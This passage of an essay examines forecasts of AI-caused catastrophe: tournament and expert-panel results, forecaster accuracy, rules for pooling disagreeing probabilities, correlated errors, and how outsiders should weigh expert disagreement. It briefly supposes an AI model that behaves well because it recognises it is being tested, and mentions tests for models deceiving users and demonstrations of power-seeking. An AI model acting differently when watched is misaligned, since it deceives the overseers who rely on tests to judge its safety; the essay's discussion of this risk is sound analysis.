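If evaluators find these abilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake's estimate hardly changes, and the gap widens to 30.3 points. It narrows, to 19.2 points, only if they find nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's probabilities of the finding into 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale for disagreement, the reduction is about 5%. The study did not ask how people would react if several surprising events happened together, so a combination might reduce the gap more.

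This is partly because a coherent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she is at 0.1% now, she can give at most a 10% chance to being at 1% or above at some later date, since a 10% chance of holding 1% already adds 0.1% to that average. The median sceptic would have risen tenfold, to 1%, after such a finding by METR, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. Sceptics who seem unwilling to change their minds may therefore just think that the evidence that would persuade them is unlikely to appear.

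For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, which would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics would move to 1% if the median superforecaster from the tournament reached 5% for extinction. Someone who trusts her peers may reasonably expect them to change their minds only for a good reason, but an outsider can't learn from such a question what that reason would be.

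Apart from their peers, the sceptics were most interested in technology capable of killing everyone and in demonstrations of AI seeking power. The concerned group was more interested in alignment research and in war between major powers, which would take its median to 40%. Several popular topics, including US economic growth of 4% a year and compulsory testing of AI systems before deployment, were irrelevant to the median member of either group.

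These conditional forecasts were not very stable. The researchers first collected quick answers that took about ten minutes, then repeated some questions for answers that took about an hour. One question asked for the probability of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one. Even allowing for differences in wording, the group had not settled whether such events would be a sign of worse to come or a warning that led people to prevent it.

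### Disagreement about time, and about arguments

Despite their different headline forecasts, the two groups gave similar chances, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

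The gap shrank further when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction through AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
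| Not in this period | 60% | 70% |

(The figures are medians, so the columns do not add up to 100%.) Many of the superforecasters who put the probability of extinction from AI well below 1% did not think AI was safe. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The two groups still differed in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory, because all the precedents count against the prediction. Another accepted this explanation but replied that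 long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, so the sceptics were still in the stronger position. Both have a point, and the first explains why demanding evidence from past cases favours the sceptics, since that evidence will be missing until late if AI really is unprecedented.

Temperament may also play a part. The sceptics spent more time on each question and kept deadlines better, so the researchers suspect that the sceptics were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to unusual ideas, but nobody has tested either explanation.

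### What a current panel expects

The figures from 2022 and 2023 predate most of the recent progress in AI. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. It began with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. It also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote reasons for their answers.

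In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the probability of AI catastrophe under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians.

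| AI-caused global catastrophe | If progress by 2030 is slow | If progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' overall probability depends on both columns, on how likely each scenario is, and on the risk in the moderate scenario between them. In 2025, the panel's experts on average gave a 28% chance to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. If the risk by 2100 in a moderate world is between 2% and 10%, the overall figure is between about 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians and uses scenario probabilities from the year before, but it shows that 2% is too low and 10% too high to report as the experts' overall forecast.

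The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of the same kind of catastrophe without assuming rapid AI progress. The newer panel's median expert gives a lower probability even when told to assume rapid progress. This difference is more likely due to who was asked than to experts becoming less worried. The newer panel looks for people whom policymakers would consult, while the tournament drew heavily on a community already worried about AI. The newer panel has also raised its expectations of AI's impact, which is some evidence against a drop in concern.

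In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, so their low estimates depend on governments responding. The median superforecaster still gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert.

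### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. They included three on benchmark tests for language models and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of these four.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
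|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In 2022, the superforecasters expected the first Olympiad gold medal by an AI in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, and a year later several of them achieved a perfect score, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

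These results are evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, and likelihood ratios show roughly how strong that evidence is. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the results all reflect the same leap in language models, and if they count as a single surprise, the ratio is about 3 to 1. This evidence applies only to forecasts of what AI can do, so a superforecaster could fully correct those forecasts and still believe that killing everyone is extremely hard.

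The risk estimate still seems to need some correction. The newer panel's experts put the risk of catastrophe five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Anyone who accepts this difference and finds that progress is faster than expected should raise the estimate accordingly.

On green technology, however, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, a result that also appears in the institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes no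 change and one that extends the current trend.

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their various long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters were neither clearly more worried nor clearly less, so scores in this tournament can't justify preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

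The lack of a correlation is weak evidence in itself, because many of the questions that had resolved were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This is partly why the mechanical rules did so well. A forecaster who always expected no pandemic would have had an excellent record at the end of 2018. High scores on such questions are evidence that a forecaster doesn't raise false alarms, but they are little help in judging whether the same person would recognise a real break with the past.

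The time span is a further obstacle. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite work by Tetlock and others on 25-year forecasts, in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some types of question but were much less accurate than on forecasts of two years or less. Nobody has comparable evidence for 75-year forecasts. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

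### Are worried forecasters worse forecasters?

An online survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 helps test whether people with high estimates of doom are carried away by the subject and misjudge ordinary AI news as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had come to the survey through a newsletter and posts about AI. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030.

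| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
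| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters guessed too low more often than too high. Their forecasts were close on three of the five benchmarks and too low on the other two, and they underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. OpenAI rates the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and the forecasters gave only a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from "medium" to "high", which it did. They clearly overestimated only public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

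This removes one reason for dismissing worried people, but it doesn't support their estimates of catastrophe. The forecasts were best where participants could extend a clear series of test scores, and worse on AI's effects in the world. Extinction is an extreme case of such an effect, with no series to extend. The forecasters also had to look only about a year ahead, which may be why they did so much better than the tournament's participants had over three years.

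Some of the newer expert panel's forecasts can already be checked, and so far AI has often progressed faster than the panel expected. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 75% on the main tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a harder tier in September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which only one had then been solved. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026. That is consistent with the 60% forecast, but if the chance was the same every year, the forecast implied only about an 8% chance by that date.

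In the panel's eighth wave, AI nearly reached the experts' year-end forecast before the survey had closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 at the time. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic. The panel does learn from such news. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 in both 2025 and this wave. Experts and superforecasters both raised their ratings, and the superforecasters, who started lower, raised theirs about twice as much.

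### Forecasters that are themselves AI

Superforecasters no longer have a clear lead over machines on questions that can be scored. Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in the spring of 2025. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) estimated that the best machines were about six months from parity with the top professionals. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were by then statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a separate test that it maintains.

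Machines can answer thousands of forecasting questions at little cost, so researchers could soon know far more about which methods work on which kinds of question, including questions about AI. Machine forecasts of extinction have the same problem as human ones, because the track record behind them comes from other kinds of question. They may also be less independent than human forecasts, since the language models that Kauk questioned seemed to repeat published estimates.

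Karger says in the interview that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that policymakers find it hard to act on a "black box number" from people recruited online. He still wants the forecasts on record so that people who debate policy can say whether they are more or less worried than the panel, and why. The panel's written reasons are at least as useful for this as its median forecasts.

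Combining forecasts produced the largest gain in accuracy in the scored part of the tournament. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's, but it was no more accurate than simply extending the trend.

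## Combining many answers into one number

Combining forecasts helped in the 2022 tournament, but it requires choosing a rule, and when opinions differ by factors of hundreds, that choice largely determines the result. Suppose five experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 60%. Depending on the rule, the pooled answer is about 19%, 10%, 5% or 1.3%.

### Four rules applied to five experts

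The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

(0.1 + 1 + 10 + 25 + 60)/5 = 96.1/5 = 19.2%

The median is the middle answer, 10%. A third rule is the geometric mean of odds, also called logarithmic pooling because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. To use it, multiply the n experts' odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

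o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and then p = o/(1 + o)

The five experts' odds are 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.1111, 0.3333 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.00000056, and the fifth root of that is 0.0562. Dividing 0.0562 by 1.0562 converts these combined odds to a probability of 5.3%.

Extremising pushes a pooled answer closer to 0 or 1, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, pooled odds of 0.0562 become 0.0562^1.5 = 0.0133, or a probability of 1.3%.

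The rules differ most in how they respond to very small answers. Here is what happens if the least worried expert becomes even less worried:

| Lowest answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Same, extremised (power 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.2% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001% | 19.2% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.17% |
| 0 | 19.2% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean of odds is 0 if even one person answers 0, whatever everyone else answers. Some respondents to surveys of AI researchers do answer 0, perhaps often because they are rounding, so an analyst using this rule has to replace the zeros with a small positive number. If one respondent in ten answers 0, replacing the zeros with 0.1% instead of 0.0001% doubles the pooled odds.

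Real panels face the same choice. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, published six members' probabilities that AI will directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group pooled them using the geometric mean of odds and reported 9.7%. The median would have been 13% and the mean 17.3%. One member wavered between 0.2% and 20% and considered pooling those two answers too. The geometric mean of odds would give about 2%, and the ordinary mean about 10%.

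### What would make each rule right

The mean is correct if exactly one of the five experts has weighed all the evidence properly, the others have nothing to add, and nobody can tell which expert is the reliable one. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being reliable, so the resulting probability is the mean of their answers, 19.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the mean, describes this case. The median is a sensible choice if errors are as likely to be too high as too low and some answers are careless.

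Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the geometric mean of odds suits experts who have the same information but interpret it differently. It can also work well if some experts know more than others. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who watch the same process but stop at different, unknown times. Those who watch longest tend to give more extreme probabilities, so the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more influence, does better than the arithmetic mean.

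If each expert has separate evidence, no kind of average is right. Suppose two experts start from a probability of 50%, find independent evidence, and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against, so together they have 9 to 1 against, and the pooled probability should be 10%. If they had started from 10% and both risen to 25%, it should be 50%. The rule is to multiply the starting odds, b, by every expert's likelihood ratio:

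o = b × (o₁/b) × (o₂/b) × … × (oₙ/b)

For the five experts, this calculation gives 98% if they all started from 1%, and 0.4% if they all started from 10%. Neither figure is credible, because researchers who have read the same arguments about AI do not have five separate bodies of evidence. But the gap between the figures shows how much the result depends on the experts' starting probabilities, which surveys do not collect.

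You cannot tell from the numbers alone which case applies. Two other commenters on the essay illustrated this with two examples. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurd, while the geometric mean of odds gives roughly 1 in 20 million. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine say 1 in 100 million, based on the length of the sequence. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 1 in 10. The answers are the same as in the lottery example, but here the mean is much closer to the truth.

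### No rule has every attractive property

Defenders of the geometric mean of odds often appeal to external Bayesianity. A rule has this property if it makes no difference whether experts update on shared evidence before or after somebody pools their answers. Suppose the five experts all receive evidence of catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 3. If each of them updates first, the mean of their new answers is 32%. If somebody takes the mean first and then updates it, the result is 42%. The geometric mean of odds gives 14.4% in either order. (The median of five answers also passes this test, at 25%.)

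This is a weaker objection to the mean than it seems. If only one of the experts is reliable, the new evidence also helps identify which one. The worried experts had thought such evidence more likely, so they now deserve more weight. With the adjusted weights, the mean is 42% in either order.

The geometric mean of odds has a different weakness when "doom" covers more than one outcome: the pooled probabilities may not add up to the pooled total. Suppose one expert gives 1% to extinction and 20% to permanent disempowerment without extinction, while another gives 20% and 1%. Both put the total at 21%, but pooling the odds of each outcome separately gives 4.8% for each, or less than half that total. The mean gives 10.5% for each outcome, which preserves the 21% total. Rescaling the pooled figures so that all outcomes, including no doom, add up to 100% still leaves the total for doom at only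 about half of the 21% both experts gave. Medians can also fail to add up correctly. If three experts each give 50% to a different one of three possible outcomes and 25% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 25%, for a total of 75%.

Dietrich and List report a theorem that explains why the conflict is unavoidable. When there are more than two possible outcomes, a pooling rule must be a mean, with equal or unequal weights, if it gives consistent probabilities, bases the pooled probability of an event only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and adopts any opinion that all the experts share. Such a mean is not externally Bayesian unless one expert has all the weight.

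Even the mean can distort an opinion that all the experts share. Suppose two events would together cause a catastrophe, and two experts think the events are independent. One gives each event 90%, so 81% for both, and the other gives each event 10%, so 1% for both. The mean for both events is 41%. But the mean for each event is 50%, which would give only 25% for both if the events were independent. The pooled probabilities therefore imply that the events are correlated, which neither expert believes.

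*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) gives another argument for pooling odds. An ideal reasoner would treat the experts' answers as evidence and update on them. If everyone starts from a common prior, the geometric mean can match the ideal reasoner's answer under certain assumptions, while the ordinary mean can do so only in trivial cases. However, people who disagree about AI catastrophe may never have had a common prior.

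### Extremising away from what?

The argument for extremising, or moving a pooled probability further from 50%, is that the average of even good forecasts is too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 99% can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this problem. Second, forecasters who know they are missing information moderate their answers, which affects the median too. If different people are missing different things, the group as a whole knows more than any member's answer suggests. For example, if many people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be far more confident.

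Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 questions about world events. The best power for the median was 1.78 among forecasters who rated themselves as more expert and 2.34 among the others. For the mean, it was 2.43 and 3.08. The less expert group needed more extremising, presumably because its members had kept their forecasts closer to 50%. By contrast, the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising because the members already share most of what they know, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015).

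This reasoning assumes that a cautious forecaster moves towards 50%. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about one day in ten, a cautious forecaster would move towards 10%. A forecast of 40% is therefore bolder than one of 30%, even though it is closer to one half. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* to argue that extremising should mean moving away from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give without any special information. With base-rate odds of b and a power of a, one way to do this is:

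extremised odds = b × (o/b)^a

For the five experts, o is 0.0562. If the base rate is 50%, a power of 1.5 gives 1.3%, as before. If the base rate is 1%, the same power gives 11.7%. Nobody knows the base rate of catastrophe for a species that builds machines more capable than itself, so extremising could cut the pooled estimate to a quarter or more than double it.

It may also be wrong to extremise at all. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that information shared among the experts weakens the case for extremising, and can make it better to move the average back towards the base rate. In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened far more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. The five experts' answers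 range from 0.1% to 60%, so they fall on both sides of nearly any base rate one might propose.

### Tests on questions that have answers

When outcomes are known, researchers can check which rule works best. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) did this in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median, and its extremised version had the best Brier score.

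Data from Metaculus broadly agree. These are the Brier scores of several rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts (lower is better):

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| Same, extremised away from 50% | 0.111 |
| Same, extremised away from 36% | 0.106 |

Only 36% of the questions resolved "yes", so the last row supports the argument about base rates, though nobody could have known that exact figure in advance. Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice between the first three rules. Without that weighting, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, which was worse than the ordinary mean scored with it.

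The best power does not carry over reliably even from one group of forecasters to another. A power of 2.5, within the range Baron and colleagues found, scored worse on Metaculus than no extremising under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Metaculus users were underconfident in the site's early years and later became much better calibrated, so a power chosen from their old forecasts would have been too high for the new ones.

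Going from these questions to extinction is a much bigger step. The tests contain few events with probabilities near 1%, where the pooling rules differ most. To tell whether 1.3% or 5.3% was the better pooled answer, a researcher would need something like a hundred comparable questions, and there are none for extinction. About one of the hundred would turn out "yes" if 1.3% were right, and about five if 5.3% were.

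Some newer methods need no past data on similar questions. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* describes one that examines how far forecasters disagree and treats the excess disagreement as noise. This method beat simple averaging in a four-year tournament. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* describes another, which asks forecasters what they think the others will say on average, uses their replies to estimate the prior, and then moves the pooled forecast away from it. Both methods could already produce a number for AI catastrophe, but the evidence that they improve accuracy would still come from other questions. The second could also wrongly treat a much-quoted survey result as the prior.

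### Weighting experts by their record

Weighting all experts equally is also a choice, and the best-known alternative is the classical model of the mathematician Roger Cooke. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts estimate the unknown quantities of interest and also answer calibration questions from their own field, for which the true values are available. They typically give a range for each quantity. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the true values should fall inside them.

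Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that determine an expert's weight. The calibration score measures how well the expert's ranges match the true values, and the information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert needs to do well on both, so very wide ranges won't earn a high weight. The method takes a lot of work, but it outperformed equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies carried out after 2006, when tested on quantities that had not been used to set the weights.

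To weight forecasts of AI catastrophe by accuracy, an organiser would need calibration questions that call for the same skill as forecasting the catastrophe. Questions about AI benchmarks would favour the tournament's AI experts, who were more worried, while questions about the cost of green hydrogen would favour the superforecasters. If the organiser gives 40% of the weight to one of the five experts and 15% to each of the others, the weighted mean is 29% when the favoured expert is the one who said 60%, and 14% when it is the one who said 0.1%. Over all the tournament's scored questions, accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so weights based on that record would probably leave the pooled estimate close to the equally weighted one.

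### A thousand experts can be worth three

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts in geopolitical tournaments almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging does not reduce errors that forecasters share, and a standard formula shows how quickly these errors limit the benefit of asking more people.

Suppose each of n experts makes an error with variance s², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent experts it would be s²/n. The n experts are therefore worth only

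n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 1,000 experts and r = 0.3, that is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.3) = 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. Ten such experts are already worth 2.7, so the other 990 together add less than one independent opinion. No number of experts can be worth more than 1/r, which is also about 3.3.

Suppose a typical expert's error is 20 percentage points. The average of 1,000 experts would typically be off by 0.6 points if their errors were independent, but by 11 points if their errors were correlated at r = 0.3. A large survey's narrow margin of error measures only how close the result is to what the whole profession would have said.

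Nobody knows r for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because nobody has observed the errors. But r is unlikely to be small among people who read the same papers and answer identically worded questions. On the tournament's questions about AI progress, superforecasters and experts were mostly wrong in the same direction. Close agreement doesn't show that r is low, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

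Kauk's 241 language models came from 33 developers, yet the standard deviation of their answers was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of that among AI researchers. About 92% of the models usually named loss of control as the most likely cause. If their errors were independent, their mean of 10.2% would have a standard error of 0.3 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 9.6% to 10.8%. But the models learned from much of the same text, so they probably share some errors. If nine tenths of the variance in their errors is shared, all 241 together provide only as much information as 1.1 independent models.

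They may be even weaker evidence about the risk. If they merely repeat published estimates, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it shouldn't change a reader's odds.

Two of Kauk's findings could suggest that the models do more than repeat estimates from their training data. Newer models' estimates were closer to one another than older models' were, though no higher. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. But newer models may also share more training data, and models at different prices may have been trained differently. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published ones out of the training data.

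## How far an outsider should defer to experts

Even good pooling only summarises what a group of experts thinks, so the reader still has to decide whether to believe them. Hanania asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, in which the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. He thinks people can generally trust an expert consensus, but sees none here. This slightly overstates the disagreement, because three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%. An outsider could accept that the risk is not negligible and stay undecided about how large it is.

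Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to judge the matter himself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, third parties' assessments of the two experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

### Applying Goldman's list to AI

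A novice usually cannot check an expert's arguments, because they depend on technical claims, but he can watch how experts answer each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, Goldman counts this as a sign that the first knows more, though a polished debater can fake it. This standard counts slightly against the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who left the concerned group's first argument out of their summary. Unusually, an educated outsider can follow many of the arguments about AI catastrophe. But some of the premises concern machines that nobody has built, so the experts cannot check them either.

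The number of experts on each side matters only under a condition that Goldman derives from probability theory. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio of this evidence is the product of two fractions:

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)

× P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

The second fraction measures how much Y's agreement adds. It is 1, and Y adds nothing, if Y believes whatever X believes, or if she agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. But if Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right and only 40% when X is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that X is right. This can hold even if she learned the argument from X, provided that she looked for flaws and would probably have found one if it were there. Many respondents to the AI surveys had hardly thought about the risk,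 so they would probably not have noticed a flaw in the usual case for worry or in the usual dismissal of it.

Coady says in *When experts disagree* that followers' agreement sometimes counts as evidence. If followers chose their leader carefully, for example, their choice would be some evidence that he is reliable.

Credentials don't settle the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, who are both pioneers of deep learning. Goldman points out that established authorities award credentials for mastering the methods and facts they consider fundamental. In AI, those are mainly methods for building systems, and no authority certifies people in predicting whether the systems will kill everyone.

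Experts' interests are easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People at AI companies have a similar reason to play down the danger, and safety researchers have a reason to play it up, since their funding depends on concern about it. A warning from an AI company's employee, or reassurance from someone who has spent years in AI safety, is therefore stronger evidence, because it goes against the speaker's interest. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to correct for, because the other experts a novice might consult share it.

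Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. In his example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can infer that the astronomer knows something the novice does not. Novices can also check forecasts of AI benchmarks once the results are known, but the forecasts scored so far do not show whom to trust about extinction.

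### When practice makes judgment reliable

When experts have no track record, an outsider can ask whether they have had any chance to become good at this kind of judgment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, agree on when to trust an expert's intuition (*Conditions for intuitive expertise*, 2009). The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse can sense that a baby is seriously ill because there are early signs and she has seen many sick babies. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not have such cues. In both cases, the expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

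AI researchers can change a training method, run an experiment and often learn within days whether the model improved, so their hunches about what will work may be very good. Safety researchers can likewise test whether a particular model deceives its users. Superforecasters have practised on hundreds of questions and seen their scores, mostly within a year. None of the three groups has had similar practice in predicting AI catastrophe, because we know of no civilization that has built machines more capable than itself.

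Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, and think it is the norm among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging a company's unpaid bills but worse at spotting fraud. Both experts and outsiders find it hard to tell where an expert's skill ends.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One of their examples is an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them and made his predictions come true. Safety researchers could face a milder version of this problem. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, each test makes the researchers more confident, whether or not the model is safe.

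These conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also reason explicitly. Goldman mentions the first moon landing. The engineers could not have practised it in full, but they could work out the steps from well-tested physics. Even without practice, an AI expert would deserve trust for a probability derived in a similar way, but not for a feeling that 10% is about right.

### Disagreement between equals

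Some readers of the AI literature are no longer novices and have formed their own view. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) distinguishes two kinds of adviser they may consult. If you treat an adviser as a guru, you believe whatever you expect she would believe if she also had your evidence. If you consider her a peer, someone as likely as you to be right about the question, you give her conclusion the same weight as your own. This is called the equal weight view, and the philosopher David Christensen has also shown sympathy for it.

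Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight watch a horse race from the same spot, and each thinks a different horse won. Neither has any reason to trust her own eyes more than her friend's, so both should become unsure. Elga argues that it would be absurd to always favour your own view in such disagreements. You could disagree with a peer a hundred times, conclude that she had made most of the mistakes, and decide that you were the better judge without ever checking who was right.

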